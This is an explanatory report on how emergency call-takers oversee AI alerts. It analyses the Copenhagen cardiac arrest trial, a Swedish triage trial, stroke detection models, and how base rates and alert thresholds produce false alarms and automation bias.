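# Human Oversight of AI Alerts in Emergency Calls: Automation Bias, Workload and Responsibility for the Decision

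## What happens in an emergency call, and where a machine alert enters it

An AI alert in an emergency call is a message that software shows the call-taker while the caller is still speaking. It suggests a condition, such as cardiac arrest, or an action, such as transferring the caller to a nurse line. The call-taker, whom many services call a dispatcher or telecommunicator, still decides what help to send and what the caller should do until it arrives. Human oversight refers to arrangements that let a person understand, check, disregard or stop an AI system's output. In an emergency call, much of that work falls to a single call-taker, who has a few seconds to do it.

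Until recently, call-centre software did not process what callers said. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, the police chief Ramos describes an American routine that has changed little since the 1980s, in which a person answers the call, enters the information into a computer system, sets a priority and sends an officer. Alerts add a step to that routine before the call-taker has settled on a priority.

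### The course of a call

In Copenhagen, researchers timed the stages of several hundred cardiac arrest calls. The city's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. People who dial 112 first reach the police, who then bring in a medical dispatcher. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, found that this opening conference took about 15 seconds on average.

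The dispatcher needs the address early so that an ambulance can be sent even if the line goes dead. The dispatcher then asks the two most important questions, whether the person is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. If the answer to both is no, the dispatcher should assume a cardiac arrest, in which the heart has stopped pumping blood. In Copenhagen, the dispatcher then sends an ambulance and a physician-staffed critical care unit. While they travel, the dispatcher talks the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), starting with where to place their hands on the patient's chest.

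In the calls that Blomberg and colleagues analysed, dispatchers recognized the cardiac arrest an average of about 1 minute 42 seconds after the call began and started CPR instructions at about 2 minutes 30 seconds. Calls lasted a little under seven minutes on average. The times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about a minute and a half for recognition. The averages cover only arrests that the software had flagged, so they probably leave out some of the least clear calls.

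Real calls often depart from this order. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies. In a Finnish study, dispatchers followed the protocol on consciousness and breathing in only 52% of cases. In an American one, recognition and CPR instructions both came later when the dispatcher pursued the caller's main complaint before asking about consciousness and breathing.

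Services use protocols to keep the questions in order. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) sorts most of these protocols into Criteria Based Dispatch and Medical Priority Dispatch, in which structured questions collect symptoms and determine the response. Criteria-based systems generally leave more to the call-taker's judgement.

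How much judgement call-takers can bring to a call depends on their background. In Copenhagen, 70% of dispatchers are nurses and 30% are paramedics, and they receive six weeks of training in communication, prioritizing calls and telephone CPR. American call-takers are often not clinicians. They learn a protocol, and many also handle police and fire calls. An earlier review that Kirby and colleagues cite found no difference in accuracy by dispatchers' level of education, but that result concerns recognizing cardiac arrests without a machine's help. Nurses may well treat an alert differently from call-takers who work from a script, because nurses have more clinical experience to weigh against it.

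### Why cardiac arrest is the test case

Cardiac arrest outside hospital became the test case for call alerts partly because the chance of survival falls with every second without resuscitation. Kirby and colleagues put survival to hospital discharge at 11.7% in Europe and 4.5% in Asia. A bystander can start chest compressions long before an ambulance arrives, but one without training will often do so only if someone on the telephone has realized that the patient needs them. Denmark also keeps a registry of cardiac arrests, which helps researchers because they can check every alert against it afterwards. This would be much harder for a vaguer complaint such as dizziness.

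Dispatchers also miss many cardiac arrests. In 108,607 older Copenhagen calls, they recognized 72.5% of the arrests, while software that researchers ran on the same calls flagged 84.1% (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*). The dispatchers' rate is within the range of 46% to 98% reported in a 2021 systematic review, cited by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, in which call-takers recognized 79% of arrests overall.

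Gasping is the obstacle to recognizing cardiac arrest that researchers describe most often. In 30% to 60% of arrests, the patient takes agonal breaths, reflex gasps that do not keep the body supplied with oxygen. Callers describe them as snoring, gasping or weak breathing, and both callers and call-takers often mistake them for normal breathing. The call-taker asks whether the patient is breathing, the caller says yes, and they go on to consider other explanations.

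Patients who gasp are also more likely to survive than those who do not. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that callers describe seizure-like symptoms in 4% to 12% of arrest calls, and that dispatchers are less likely to recognize these arrests, although these patients, too, survive more often. The arrests that dispatchers find hard to recognize therefore include many of the patients whom early CPR could still save. Only 2% of calls that describe a seizure turn out to be arrests, so a call-taker who hears "seizure" has good reason to think of epilepsy.

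Some callers are not with the patient and cannot see them. Others do not speak the call-taker's language well enough, or contradict themselves. In an American study that Kirby and colleagues review, callers gave contradictory information about consciousness in 54% of the cardiac arrests that call-takers did not recognize. Evidence on the effect of callers' distress is mixed. A Taiwanese study found that only 8.4% of callers were crying, yelling or otherwise unable to cooperate, and that these callers began compressions quickly once the call-taker had reassured them. Two other studies found that the caller's emotional state delayed recognition.

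### From call audio to a message on the screen

The software in Copenhagen works from the same conversation that the dispatcher hears. Speech recognition transcribes the call as it happens, and a machine learning model trained on earlier calls estimates the probability that the call concerns a cardiac arrest. The model updates this estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far.

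Because the estimate is cumulative, a late remark can change it. Kirby and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which witnesses described the patient as blue or purple in 16.5% of arrests, and such a description may raise the estimated probability a minute into a call that had sounded harmless. If the dispatcher never asks about breathing, the caller may never mention it, and the model then has less information. The software's estimate is therefore not independent of the dispatcher's judgment, and a caller who is wrong about the breathing can mislead both the software and the dispatcher.

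The software issues an alert only when the probability of cardiac arrest passes a threshold that the service or the developer sets in advance. A lower threshold catches more arrests, and catches them earlier, but produces more false alarms. In Copenhagen, once the probability passed the threshold, the software could show a conspicuous message on the dispatcher's main screen without otherwise interfering with their work. Dispatchers were free to ignore the message, but those who accepted it had instructions to send the ambulance and the physician-staffed unit immediately.

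On average, the probability crossed the threshold a little over 80 seconds into the call, about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognized the cardiac arrest themselves. An alert can therefore help a call-taker recognize an arrest sooner, or recognize one they would otherwise have missed. In the randomized trial, though, dispatchers who saw the alerts did not recognize significantly more arrests than those who did not see them.

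Technical failures can also keep an alert from reaching the dispatcher. During the Copenhagen trial, the software processed only 74.7% of the 226,130 calls received because of downtime. A dispatcher who saw no message could not tell whether the software had calculated a low probability or was not running.

### Alerts that raise the response and alerts that lower it

Some alerts, such as "suspect cardiac arrest", raise the response by suggesting more or faster help. Others, such as the prompts in Seattle that point call-takers towards a nurse line, lower the response by suggesting less or slower help. The same human mistake has different consequences with each type of alert.

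If a call-taker follows a false cardiac arrest alert, an ambulance and a physician drive to someone who has, for example, only fainted, and for a while they cannot go to anyone else. The caller may also give chest compressions to someone whose heart is beating. But the crew will discover the error when it arrives. If the call-taker ignores a correct alert, the patient may die without CPR.

With nurse-line prompts, by contrast, the more serious error is to follow a wrong prompt, because a seriously ill person is then left without an ambulance, and no crew is on the way who could notice the mistake. The nurse may still catch it, but only by telephone and after a delay. Ignoring a correct prompt wastes an ambulance journey. Habitually following the software is therefore much safer with cardiac arrest alerts than with nurse-line prompts.

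Transcription, translation and question checklists are different tools from alerts, although one product may combine them. Transcription puts the caller's words on the screen and translation puts them into another language, but neither proposes a condition or a response. However, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes live transcription tools that also pick out emergency-related keywords and produce a written alert.

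A checklist provides questions. Dispatchers in Snohomish County, Washington, are piloting an assistant called Cora that logs notes and addresses and displays guides and questions for the type of emergency at hand, but does not determine what they ask, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. Tools like these can do harm when they fail, for example by dropping the "not" from "not breathing" in a transcript, but they give the call-taker no recommendation to accept or reject.

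### How common such tools are

The best-known recent figure, from December 2026, is Carey's (2026) report in *Survey* that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents thought that AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. The next day, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) attributed very similar findings to APCO International, an association of public safety communications officials, and RapidSOS, a technology company. The two articles list the same priority uses and probably describe the same survey. If they do, the difference between 42% and two-thirds presumably comes from the word "exploring", which can include centres that have done little more than look into AI.

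Both numbers are best treated as rough. RapidSOS sells technology to 911 centres. APCO also has an interest. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* records a September 2026 partnership that brings APCO's protocols into a call-assistance tool made by the vendor GovWorx. The survey questioned people rather than centres, so its percentages are shares of centres only if each centre supplied one respondent. The results also depend heavily on how the organizers recruited the 740 respondents, since people interested in AI are more likely to answer questions about it.

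Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports an earlier survey in which one in four centres that had already adopted AI used it for real-time transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. These figures appear to come from the 2025 Pulse of 9-1-1 report. NENA's *ICYMI* (2025) describes that report as a joint project of NENA, another 911 association and the vendor Carbyne, so a seller of the technology helped run this survey too.

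High adoption figures can also refer to AI that plays no part in emergency calls. In Utah, 24 of 28 call centres already use AI, but for chatbots on non-emergency lines, according to FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*. The share of centres where software warns a call-taker mid-call of a possible cardiac arrest is probably far below 42%.

### Terms for accuracy and for human error

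The table below defines the terms that recur in research on alerts. The examples in the first four rows use rounded figures from the Copenhagen software.

| Term | Meaning | Example from a call |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that the software (or a person) flags | Of 100 calls about a real arrest, the software flags 85 |
| Specificity | The share of other calls that it correctly leaves unflagged | Of 1,000 calls about something else, 974 produce no alert |
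| Positive predictive value | The share of alerts that turn out to be correct | Of 100 cardiac arrest alerts, 18 concern a real arrest |
| Base rate | How common the condition is among all calls | About 7 calls in 1,000 concern an arrest |
| Over-reliance | Following the machine when it is wrong | The patient is awake and talking, but the call-taker keeps to the arrest response that the alert suggested |
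| Under-reliance | Disregarding the machine when it is right | A correct alert appears, the caller mentions snoring, and the call-taker decides that the patient is asleep |
| Automation bias | The tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence | After a nurse-line prompt, the call-taker stops asking about chest pain |
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong alert | The call-taker transfers a caller with a heart attack to the nurse line because the prompt suggested it |
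| Omission error | Failing to act because the machine gave no alert | The caller describes gasping, the screen stays blank, and the call-taker gives no CPR instructions |
| Override | A human decision that departs from what the alert suggests | The call-taker sends an ambulance despite a nurse-line prompt |
| Alert fatigue | Declining response to alerts after many false or useless ones | After a month of false arrest alerts, the call-taker barely glances at the next one |

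Commission and omission errors are both forms of over-reliance, because a call-taker can place too much trust in the absence of an alert as well as in an alert. Automation bias is one possible cause of these errors, but an error alone does not prove it. For example, a call-taker may ask every question on the protocol, hear from the caller that the patient is not breathing, and send a full response to someone who is asleep. If an alert was on the screen, this counts as a commission error, even though the caller's account would have led most people to the same decision without the alert. Overriding an alert protects the patient if the alert is wrong, but is under-reliance if the alert is right.

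## The Copenhagen trial: what call-takers did with cardiac arrest alerts

Before any dispatcher in Copenhagen saw an alert, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues tested the software on old recordings in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (2019). They retrieved 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software recognized 84.1% of the arrests, while the dispatchers who had taken the calls recognized 72.5%, a difference of just over 100 patients. The software was also faster, with a median recognition time of 44 seconds compared with 54 for the dispatchers. However, it raised more false suspicions. About one in five of its flags was correct, compared with one in three of the dispatchers' suspicions.

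These figures suggested that alerts could help if dispatchers acted on the correct ones. The recordings could not show whether they would, because the dispatchers in them had received no alerts. Blomberg and colleagues therefore ran the same model on live calls in a randomized trial from September 2018 to the end of 2019.

### How the trial worked

Whenever the software suspected a cardiac arrest, a random number generator assigned the call to one of two groups. In the intervention group, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, gives the wording as "Suspect cardiac arrest". In the control group, the system recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not show it. All dispatchers took part, and because the researchers randomized calls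 rather than people, the same dispatcher could receive an alert on one call and none on the next.

Dispatchers could ignore the alert or send the full cardiac arrest response at once, on suspicion alone. The system logged the time of every alert.

The trial was double-masked, but a dispatcher who saw an alert knew that the call was in the intervention group. A dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell whether the software had suppressed one. The evaluators who later listened to the recordings did not know which group a call belonged to. Their masking matters more because they had to judge from the conversation when the dispatcher had recognized the arrest.

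The software flagged 5,847 calls during the trial, and the researchers randomized 5,242 of them, leaving out calls in which the alert came only after the dispatcher had put the caller on hold to consult a physician. They then excluded 4,588 (87.5%) of the randomized calls. Most of these were false alerts, meaning that the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no matching arrest. The researchers also removed repeat calls about the same incident, calls from the police, calls forwarded from the out-of-hours service, arrests that ambulance crews had witnessed, and cases in which someone had started CPR before calling. This left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 without.

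A quarter of all calls never reached the software because its servers were too small for the load and went down. The downtime was spread evenly across times of day, dispatchers, and calls with and without a cardiac arrest, so it probably did not favour either trial group. The researchers extended the trial to make up for the lost calls.

The patients were 70 years old on average, and more than four in five arrests happened in a residential setting. The two groups were similar, apart from a few differences that could easily be due to chance. In the alert group, 17 callers could not get to the patient, compared with 8 in the control group. Dispatchers find such arrests harder to recognize, so this imbalance may have hidden a little of the alert's benefit.

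### What changed when dispatchers saw the alert

Very little changed, as the trial's main results show.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
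| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time from start of call to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

The published paper contains some errors. Its table gives the recognition rate with alerts as 93.7%, but 296 of 318 is 93.1%, and one sentence assigns the numbers of recognized arrests to the wrong groups. The paper also reports a P value of .15 for the difference in recognition, but a standard test on the printed counts gives about .23. These errors do not change the conclusion, because neither P value is close to the usual threshold of .05.

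The difference in recognition was 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.1 points (√(0.931 × 0.069/318 + 0.905 × 0.095/336)). The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from about −1.6 to +6.8 points. The data are therefore consistent with the alert having no effect on recognition, reducing it slightly or improving it considerably.

The possible benefit looks larger when measured against the arrests that dispatchers would otherwise have missed. Without alerts, they missed 32 of 336 arrests, or 9.5%. At that rate they would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group, but they missed 22. The best estimate is therefore that the alert prevented about eight misses, roughly a quarter of those expected. This estimate is very uncertain, and the alert could have prevented more than half of the expected misses or increased them by about a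 fifth.

Dispatchers recognized more than 90% of the arrests in both groups but started CPR instructions in fewer than two thirds. Some callers could not reach the patient, and about a quarter were health care workers. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe research in which dispatchers took a more passive role with health care workers, believing that these callers could manage without further help. Even if an alert helped dispatchers recognize every arrest, much of this gap would remain, because the alert does not show whether the caller needs coaching.

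### Why the alerts changed so little

The dispatchers had little room to improve, which partly explains the result. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, so a dispatcher who obeyed every alert would have recognized all of them. Dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5%, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 percentage points. Based on the earlier recordings, the researchers had planned for a gain of 10 points and calculated that they needed 712 arrests to detect it, but they ended up with 654. Even if the alert had halved the number of misses, a trial of this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of producing a significant result.

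Dispatchers did much worse on cardiac arrests as a whole, recognizing 77.5% of the 1,110 arrests among the calls that the software processed and missing about 250. Only 54 of those misses were among the 654 arrests in the trial's main analysis. Many of the others were probably in calls that the software had not flagged, so following the alerts more closely would not have helped those patients.

There was limited room for improvement, so the trial could easily fail to detect a benefit. This does not explain why dispatchers missed 22 arrests with a correct alert on the screen, or why those who did recognize an arrest were no quicker.

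The timing suggests that alerts often arrived when dispatchers were already becoming suspicious. In the control group, dispatchers recognized the arrest 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared. Seeing the alert shortened this delay by only two seconds. The software analyzed the same conversation the dispatcher was hearing, so a caller's remark that the patient was not breathing normally would have both triggered the alert and made the dispatcher suspicious.

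The software may even have picked up the dispatcher's own suspicion. Some evidence for this comes from *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built a stroke model in Copenhagen, using speech recognition trained on emergency calls, and found that "ambulance" was the word that most strongly pushed it towards predicting a stroke. They think the model had learned to mimic call-takers, who mention an ambulance once they suspect something serious. If the cardiac arrest model learned similar cues, some of its alerts repeated what dispatchers had just worked out, but nobody has tested this for cardiac arrest.

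Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had treated every alert as recognition of an arrest, they would have recognized the 296 arrests about 20 seconds sooner and would also have recognized the 22 they missed. Twenty seconds is a long time in an arrest, but most dispatchers apparently continued with their own questions until they were satisfied. The alert may have led some of them to send help earlier without changing when they recognized the arrest, but the trial's outcomes did not include the time of dispatch.

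Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to poor compliance and write that, in hindsight, they should have given dispatchers more training. The 22 misses support this explanation, since in each call the dispatcher had a correct alert but did not recognize the arrest. The other 296 calls are harder to interpret because the published results do not show whether dispatchers followed the alert or ignored it and recognized the arrest on their own.

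Training can change what Danish dispatchers do. In a study by Gram and colleagues that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues review, dispatchers learned to use their protocol strictly on every call, with pop-up reminders on the screen, and their recognition of cardiac arrest rose from 82% to 93%. But this was a before-and-after comparison without randomization, and the reminders were part of a protocol the dispatchers already knew. The study therefore doesn't show that training would make them accept a prediction from software, particularly when most of its alerts were false.

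Dispatchers also could not see why an alert had appeared. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the Copenhagen software as an example of a tool that does not explain its predictions. If the caller has just said that the patient is breathing, a dispatcher who sees only "Suspect cardiac arrest" cannot know whether the software reacted to a description of gasping or misrecognized a word. The lack of explanation is a plausible reason for dispatchers to doubt the alerts, but the trial did not compare alerts with and without explanations, just as it did not compare trained with untrained dispatchers.

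The last explanation is that the control group benefited from the alerts too. Dispatchers who had seen alerts on some calls may have learned to listen for the same signs on others, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the trial's registration also includes the question of whether any increase in recognition would be due to the alerts or to something else. Dispatchers' overall recognition rate was 77.5% during the trial, up from 72.5% in the 2014 calls. Learning could explain that rise, but so could anything else that changed at the centre in those four years. Randomizing dispatchers or whole call centres would have been a better safeguard against this effect on the control group, but it would have required a much larger trial.

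### What the trial could not measure

Excluding false alerts made sense because the trial measured how many real arrests dispatchers recognize. But it also removed every call in which an alert could have misled a dispatcher into treating another condition as an arrest. Suppose a caller reports a faint, the alert appears, and the dispatcher stops asking questions and has the caller start chest compressions. This is a commission error, but the call would have been excluded because the registry contained no arrest for it. The main comparison therefore cannot show whether visible alerts led to more such errors than hidden ones.

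The trial could not measure omission errors either, because the researchers randomized a call only once the software had suspected an arrest, so calls without an alert never entered the trial. The software failed to flag about 15% of the 1,110 arrests. Relying on the software might or might not have made dispatchers slower to suspect an arrest in those calls. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare them with dispatchers working without the software.

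Dispatchers also struggle to recognise the arrests that the software misses. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that when Blomberg's group later analysed these arrests, the caller had presented a different condition in 31% of cases and described normal breathing in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%. If the absence of an alert reassures dispatchers, it does so on the calls where they most need to keep asking questions.

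The trial also took place in one city, where every dispatcher was a nurse or paramedic, and its outcomes did not include survival. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of research published since 2021, rates the trial's risk of bias as "some concerns", the middle grade on the scale it used.

Later publications sometimes present the result as more favourable than it was. Puticiu and colleagues write that the trial "further validated" real-time support, and give the two recognition rates without mentioning that the difference was not significant. Scholz, Collatz-Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in Emergency Medical Services dispatching*, state that speech recognition software can increase recognition of cardiac arrest by 16%. That figure matches the ratio of 84.1% to 72.5% in the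 2014 recordings, when no dispatcher saw an alert. Wenstrup and colleagues report that the Copenhagen service has put the cardiac arrest model into daily use, and they take the trial as evidence that such a tool needs call-takers' input.

### Other studies in which dispatchers used the software

Of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues found, only two were randomized trials. The second, from Sweden, ended very differently. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied how dispatchers chose between patients when several were waiting and only one ambulance was free. A nurse had already spoken to each patient and given them a low priority. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In the intervention group, the software then marked the patient it rated most at risk. In the control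 group, it calculated the scores but hid them. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses and decided whom to help first.

The researchers compared each decision with the patients' National Early Warning Scores, which ambulance crews calculate from vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Across 1,245 situations, the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score 68.3% of the time with the software's advice and 62.5% of the time without it. Choosing at random would have sent it to that patient 55.7% of the time.

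Dispatchers clearly took the software's advice. They agreed with its choice in 80.9% of cases when they could see it, compared with 54.0% when they could not. If they had always followed it, the ambulance would have gone to the patient with the highest score in 72.2% of cases, so their overrides did more harm than good.

The benefit to patients is much less certain than the effect on dispatchers. The improvement only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers report that using a different random seed to fill in missing vital signs could remove that significance. They also stopped the trial early so that it could be included in a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate its risk of bias as high. Oddly, 200 of the 350 comparisons excluded for breaking the protocol had first been assigned to the control group. The researchers suspect that dispatchers who were not shown the advice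 sometimes reran the comparison in the hope of getting it. None of these problems could plausibly account for the 27-point rise in agreement.

Several differences may explain why Swedish dispatchers followed the software and Danish ones seemingly did not. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they were ready for it, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared in the middle of a conversation. The Swedish dispatchers were also choosing which patient to send an ambulance to first, so following the software did not require an extra ambulance. Their own judgement was only slightly better than chance, so the software had more room to improve on it. The two trials did not vary these conditions, so they cannot show which of them mattered.

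The Swedish trial also offers evidence on two of the explanations for the Copenhagen result. Its researchers looked for learning in the control group and found no improvement over nearly four years. This makes spillover somewhat less likely in general, although a ranking of waiting patients offers less to learn from than an alert during a call. The trial also showed dispatchers how confident the model was, in red or orange, but giving people more information about a prediction evidently does not guarantee that they will use that information. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of the high-confidence suggestions and 80.3% of the low-confidence ones, even though the high-confidence suggestions would have been right in 78.5% of cases and the low-confidence ones in 67.4%.

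*Race against time*, a thesis on how dispatch centres handle cardiac arrest, reports another Swedish comparison, in which dispatchers did better on five of six performance measures with a new decision support system called STEP than with a criteria-based one. The comparison did not involve alerts like those in Copenhagen, and because it was between two whole systems, it cannot isolate the effect of showing someone an alert.

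Lee and colleagues' review includes no interview studies, which might reveal why individual dispatchers accept or dismiss alerts. Apart from the two trials, it covers model development, evaluations of existing software on past calls, and simulations. It excluded conference papers and relied on English search terms, so it may have missed some work.

### Studies that tested only the software

In most of the remaining research, as in the 2019 Copenhagen study, researchers run software on past calls and compare its output with what call-takers did. In a Swedish example described by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, Byrsell and colleagues trained a model on 3,944 cardiac arrest calls and 39,888 others, then tested it on calls from 2018 that included 851 arrests. The model recognized 36% of the arrests within a minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers. Its median time to recognition was 72 seconds,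 compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers.

By the end of the call, however, the model and the dispatchers had recognized about the same number of cardiac arrests. The model found 52 that dispatchers missed and missed 38 that they found. Even if dispatchers had accepted every correct alert, they would have recognized only 6% more of the arrests. Most of the potential benefit was in speed, which did not improve when Copenhagen dispatchers saw alerts in live calls.

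Stroke recognition has more room for improvement. Wenstrup and colleagues tested their model on 344,030 calls made in 2021 to Copenhagen's medical helpline, which has a separate number from the emergency line. Of these calls, 757 were for strokes. Call-takers recognized 52.7% of the strokes and the model 63.0%, so the model found about 80 more, and it did so with about 500 fewer false positives. The cardiac arrest software, by contrast, recognized more arrests than call-takers did but also raised more false alarms.

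To estimate what this might mean in practice, Wenstrup and colleagues simulated call-takers who followed fixed rules. In one simulation, the call-taker changed every "no stroke" to "stroke" whenever the model predicted one. The researchers warn that such rules are not feasible in practice and treat the results as preliminary. The simulation assumes that call-takers follow the model, a behaviour that the cardiac arrest trial failed to produce. Scholz and colleagues' study of stroke calls to the Copenhagen emergency service likewise estimated potential impact and did not test how dispatchers respond.

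In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested a model that combined call transcripts with patients' hospital records and prescriptions. On 2,980 past calls to the centre in Bergen, Norway, it had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%. They also tried it on a few calls that operators had got wrong. It identified 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed, but ruled out stroke in only 9 of 41 cases where they had wrongly suspected it. These numbers are too small for firm conclusions, and no operator saw the model's output.

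The Norwegian sample also had a much higher share of strokes (23% of calls) than a call centre normally receives. With a specificity of 79.6%, the model would flag about one in five non-stroke calls. That could produce about 11,000 false alerts a year at a centre like Bergen's, which handles about 56,000 emergency calls annually. The researchers had not yet adjusted the threshold for use in live calls.

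## Why most alerts are false, and why correct ones get ignored

More than four in five of the Copenhagen alerts were false, so dispatchers had some reason to doubt them. The software was fairly accurate, but cardiac arrests are rare, and even a small error rate across a very large number of other calls produces many false alerts.

### From accuracy to false alerts

During the trial, the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned an arrest and 167,939 did not. Blomberg and colleagues report a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, which together give the expected number of alerts:

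- Correct alerts: 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 944
- False alerts: 0.026 × 167,939 ≈ 4,366
- Positive predictive value: 944 / (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

The software flagged only about one in 38 of the calls that did not involve an arrest, but there were 151 such calls for every arrest. These two rates are approximate, and the software flagged 5,847 calls, about 540 more than they imply.

An alert still gives the dispatcher a lot of information. Before an alert, the odds that a call concerns an arrest are 1 to 151. The alert multiplies those odds by 0.850/0.026, or about 33, which brings them to roughly 1 to 4.6. The probability rises from 0.7% to 17.8%, but the call is still much more likely to be about something else.

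The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If cardiac arrests were half as common, only about 10% of the same software's alerts would be correct. For half of its alerts in Copenhagen to be correct, it would need a specificity of about 99.4%. Dispatchers alone had a specificity of 99.6%, and 55.8% of their suspicions were correct, although they recognized only 77.5% of the arrests.

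The problem also occurs outside emergency calls. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value.

### What happens when the threshold moves

The table below shows how the threshold affects the balance between missed arrests and false alerts. Only the middle row comes from the trial, which used a single threshold. The other two rows are illustrative and assume that the software's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for arrests and one for other calls, positioned to match the trial's sensitivity and specificity.

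| Threshold | Arrests flagged | Arrests missed | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (specificity 99.6%) | 697 | 413 | 672 | 51% |
| As in the trial (specificity 97.4%) | 944 | 166 | 4,366 | 18% |
| Lower (specificity 95.0%) | 1,009 | 101 | 8,397 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from the value in the top row to the trial's setting catches 247 more arrests, adding about 15 false alerts for each. Lowering it again catches only 65 more and adds about 62 false alerts for each. The clearest arrests pass even a high threshold, and those caught as it is lowered sound increasingly like other calls.

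The top row uses the dispatchers' specificity. At that setting, the software would flag 63% of the arrests, fewer than dispatchers recognized. If the bell-curve assumption is roughly right, the software found more arrests than dispatchers mainly because its threshold was set to flag calls more readily. It may not have been better at telling arrests from other calls. The real scores may not follow a bell curve, though, and the software was also faster than the dispatchers.

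In most safety-related work, designers accept many false alarms to miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which an alarm sounds at the slightest deviation from normal. The approach makes sense if people keep responding to the alarms.

### Alerts that would have changed the response

For 2,764 of the 4,283 false alerts among the randomized calls, obeying the alert would have used no extra resources, because the dispatcher sent the full cardiac arrest response anyway. Many of these patients were presumably very ill for another reason. The other 1,519 calls received a lesser response, and obeying the alert would have upgraded it.

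Most correct alerts would not have changed much, since dispatchers usually recognized the cardiac arrest themselves. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognized the 54 arrests they missed in the trial's main analysis, but they would also have upgraded 1,519 other calls, about 28 for each of those arrests. Over the 16 months of the trial, that is about three needless upgrades a day and one more recognized arrest every nine days.

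Blomberg and colleagues estimate that this would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. They count all 1,519 upgrades as additional journeys, so the true increase would be smaller if some of those calls already had such an ambulance on the way. The increase would probably affect the physician-staffed units more.

In these counts, alerts that contradicted the dispatcher were also rarely right. Of the 1,573 alerts that would have changed the response, only 54 (3.4%) concerned an arrest. This figure is rough because some of the 54 patients may have received the full response for another reason, and the researchers had excluded some arrests before counting. But it suggests that a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert after listening to the call will be right about 28 times out of 29.

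### When an alert is worth obeying

Even a 3.4% chance of cardiac arrest may justify sending help, depending on how much good the response does if the alert is correct and how much harm it does if the alert is false.

Let p be the probability that the call concerns an arrest. Let B be the benefit of sending the full response to a patient who needs it and would otherwise not get it, and C the cost of sending it needlessly. The dispatcher who acts on the alert gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Acting is therefore worthwhile on average if

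pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the dispatcher should act if

p > C / (B + C)

A 1% chance of an arrest is enough if the benefit is 99 times the harm, but the chance must be above 50% if the two are equal.

If a dispatcher knows only that an alert has appeared, p is 17.8%, and acting is worthwhile if B is more than 4.6 times C. If the dispatcher has also heard the caller and is not convinced, p falls to about 3.4%, and B must be more than 28 times C for acting to be worthwhile.

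Suppose that recognizing an arrest during the call raises the patient's chance of survival by three percentage points, a figure invented for this example. Saving one more life would then mean about 33 more recognized arrests and about 940 needless responses. Following the alerts would save lives overall only if fewer than one in 940 needless responses led to a death, for example because the ambulance was unavailable for someone else.

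A needless response does little harm on a quiet night with several ambulances free, but much more when only one is left. The harm also depends on the action. Asking the caller again whether the patient is breathing normally takes a few seconds, so it is probably worthwhile even if the alert has only a 3.4% chance of being right. Sending a physician, as dispatchers had to do when they accepted a Copenhagen alert, requires more confidence.

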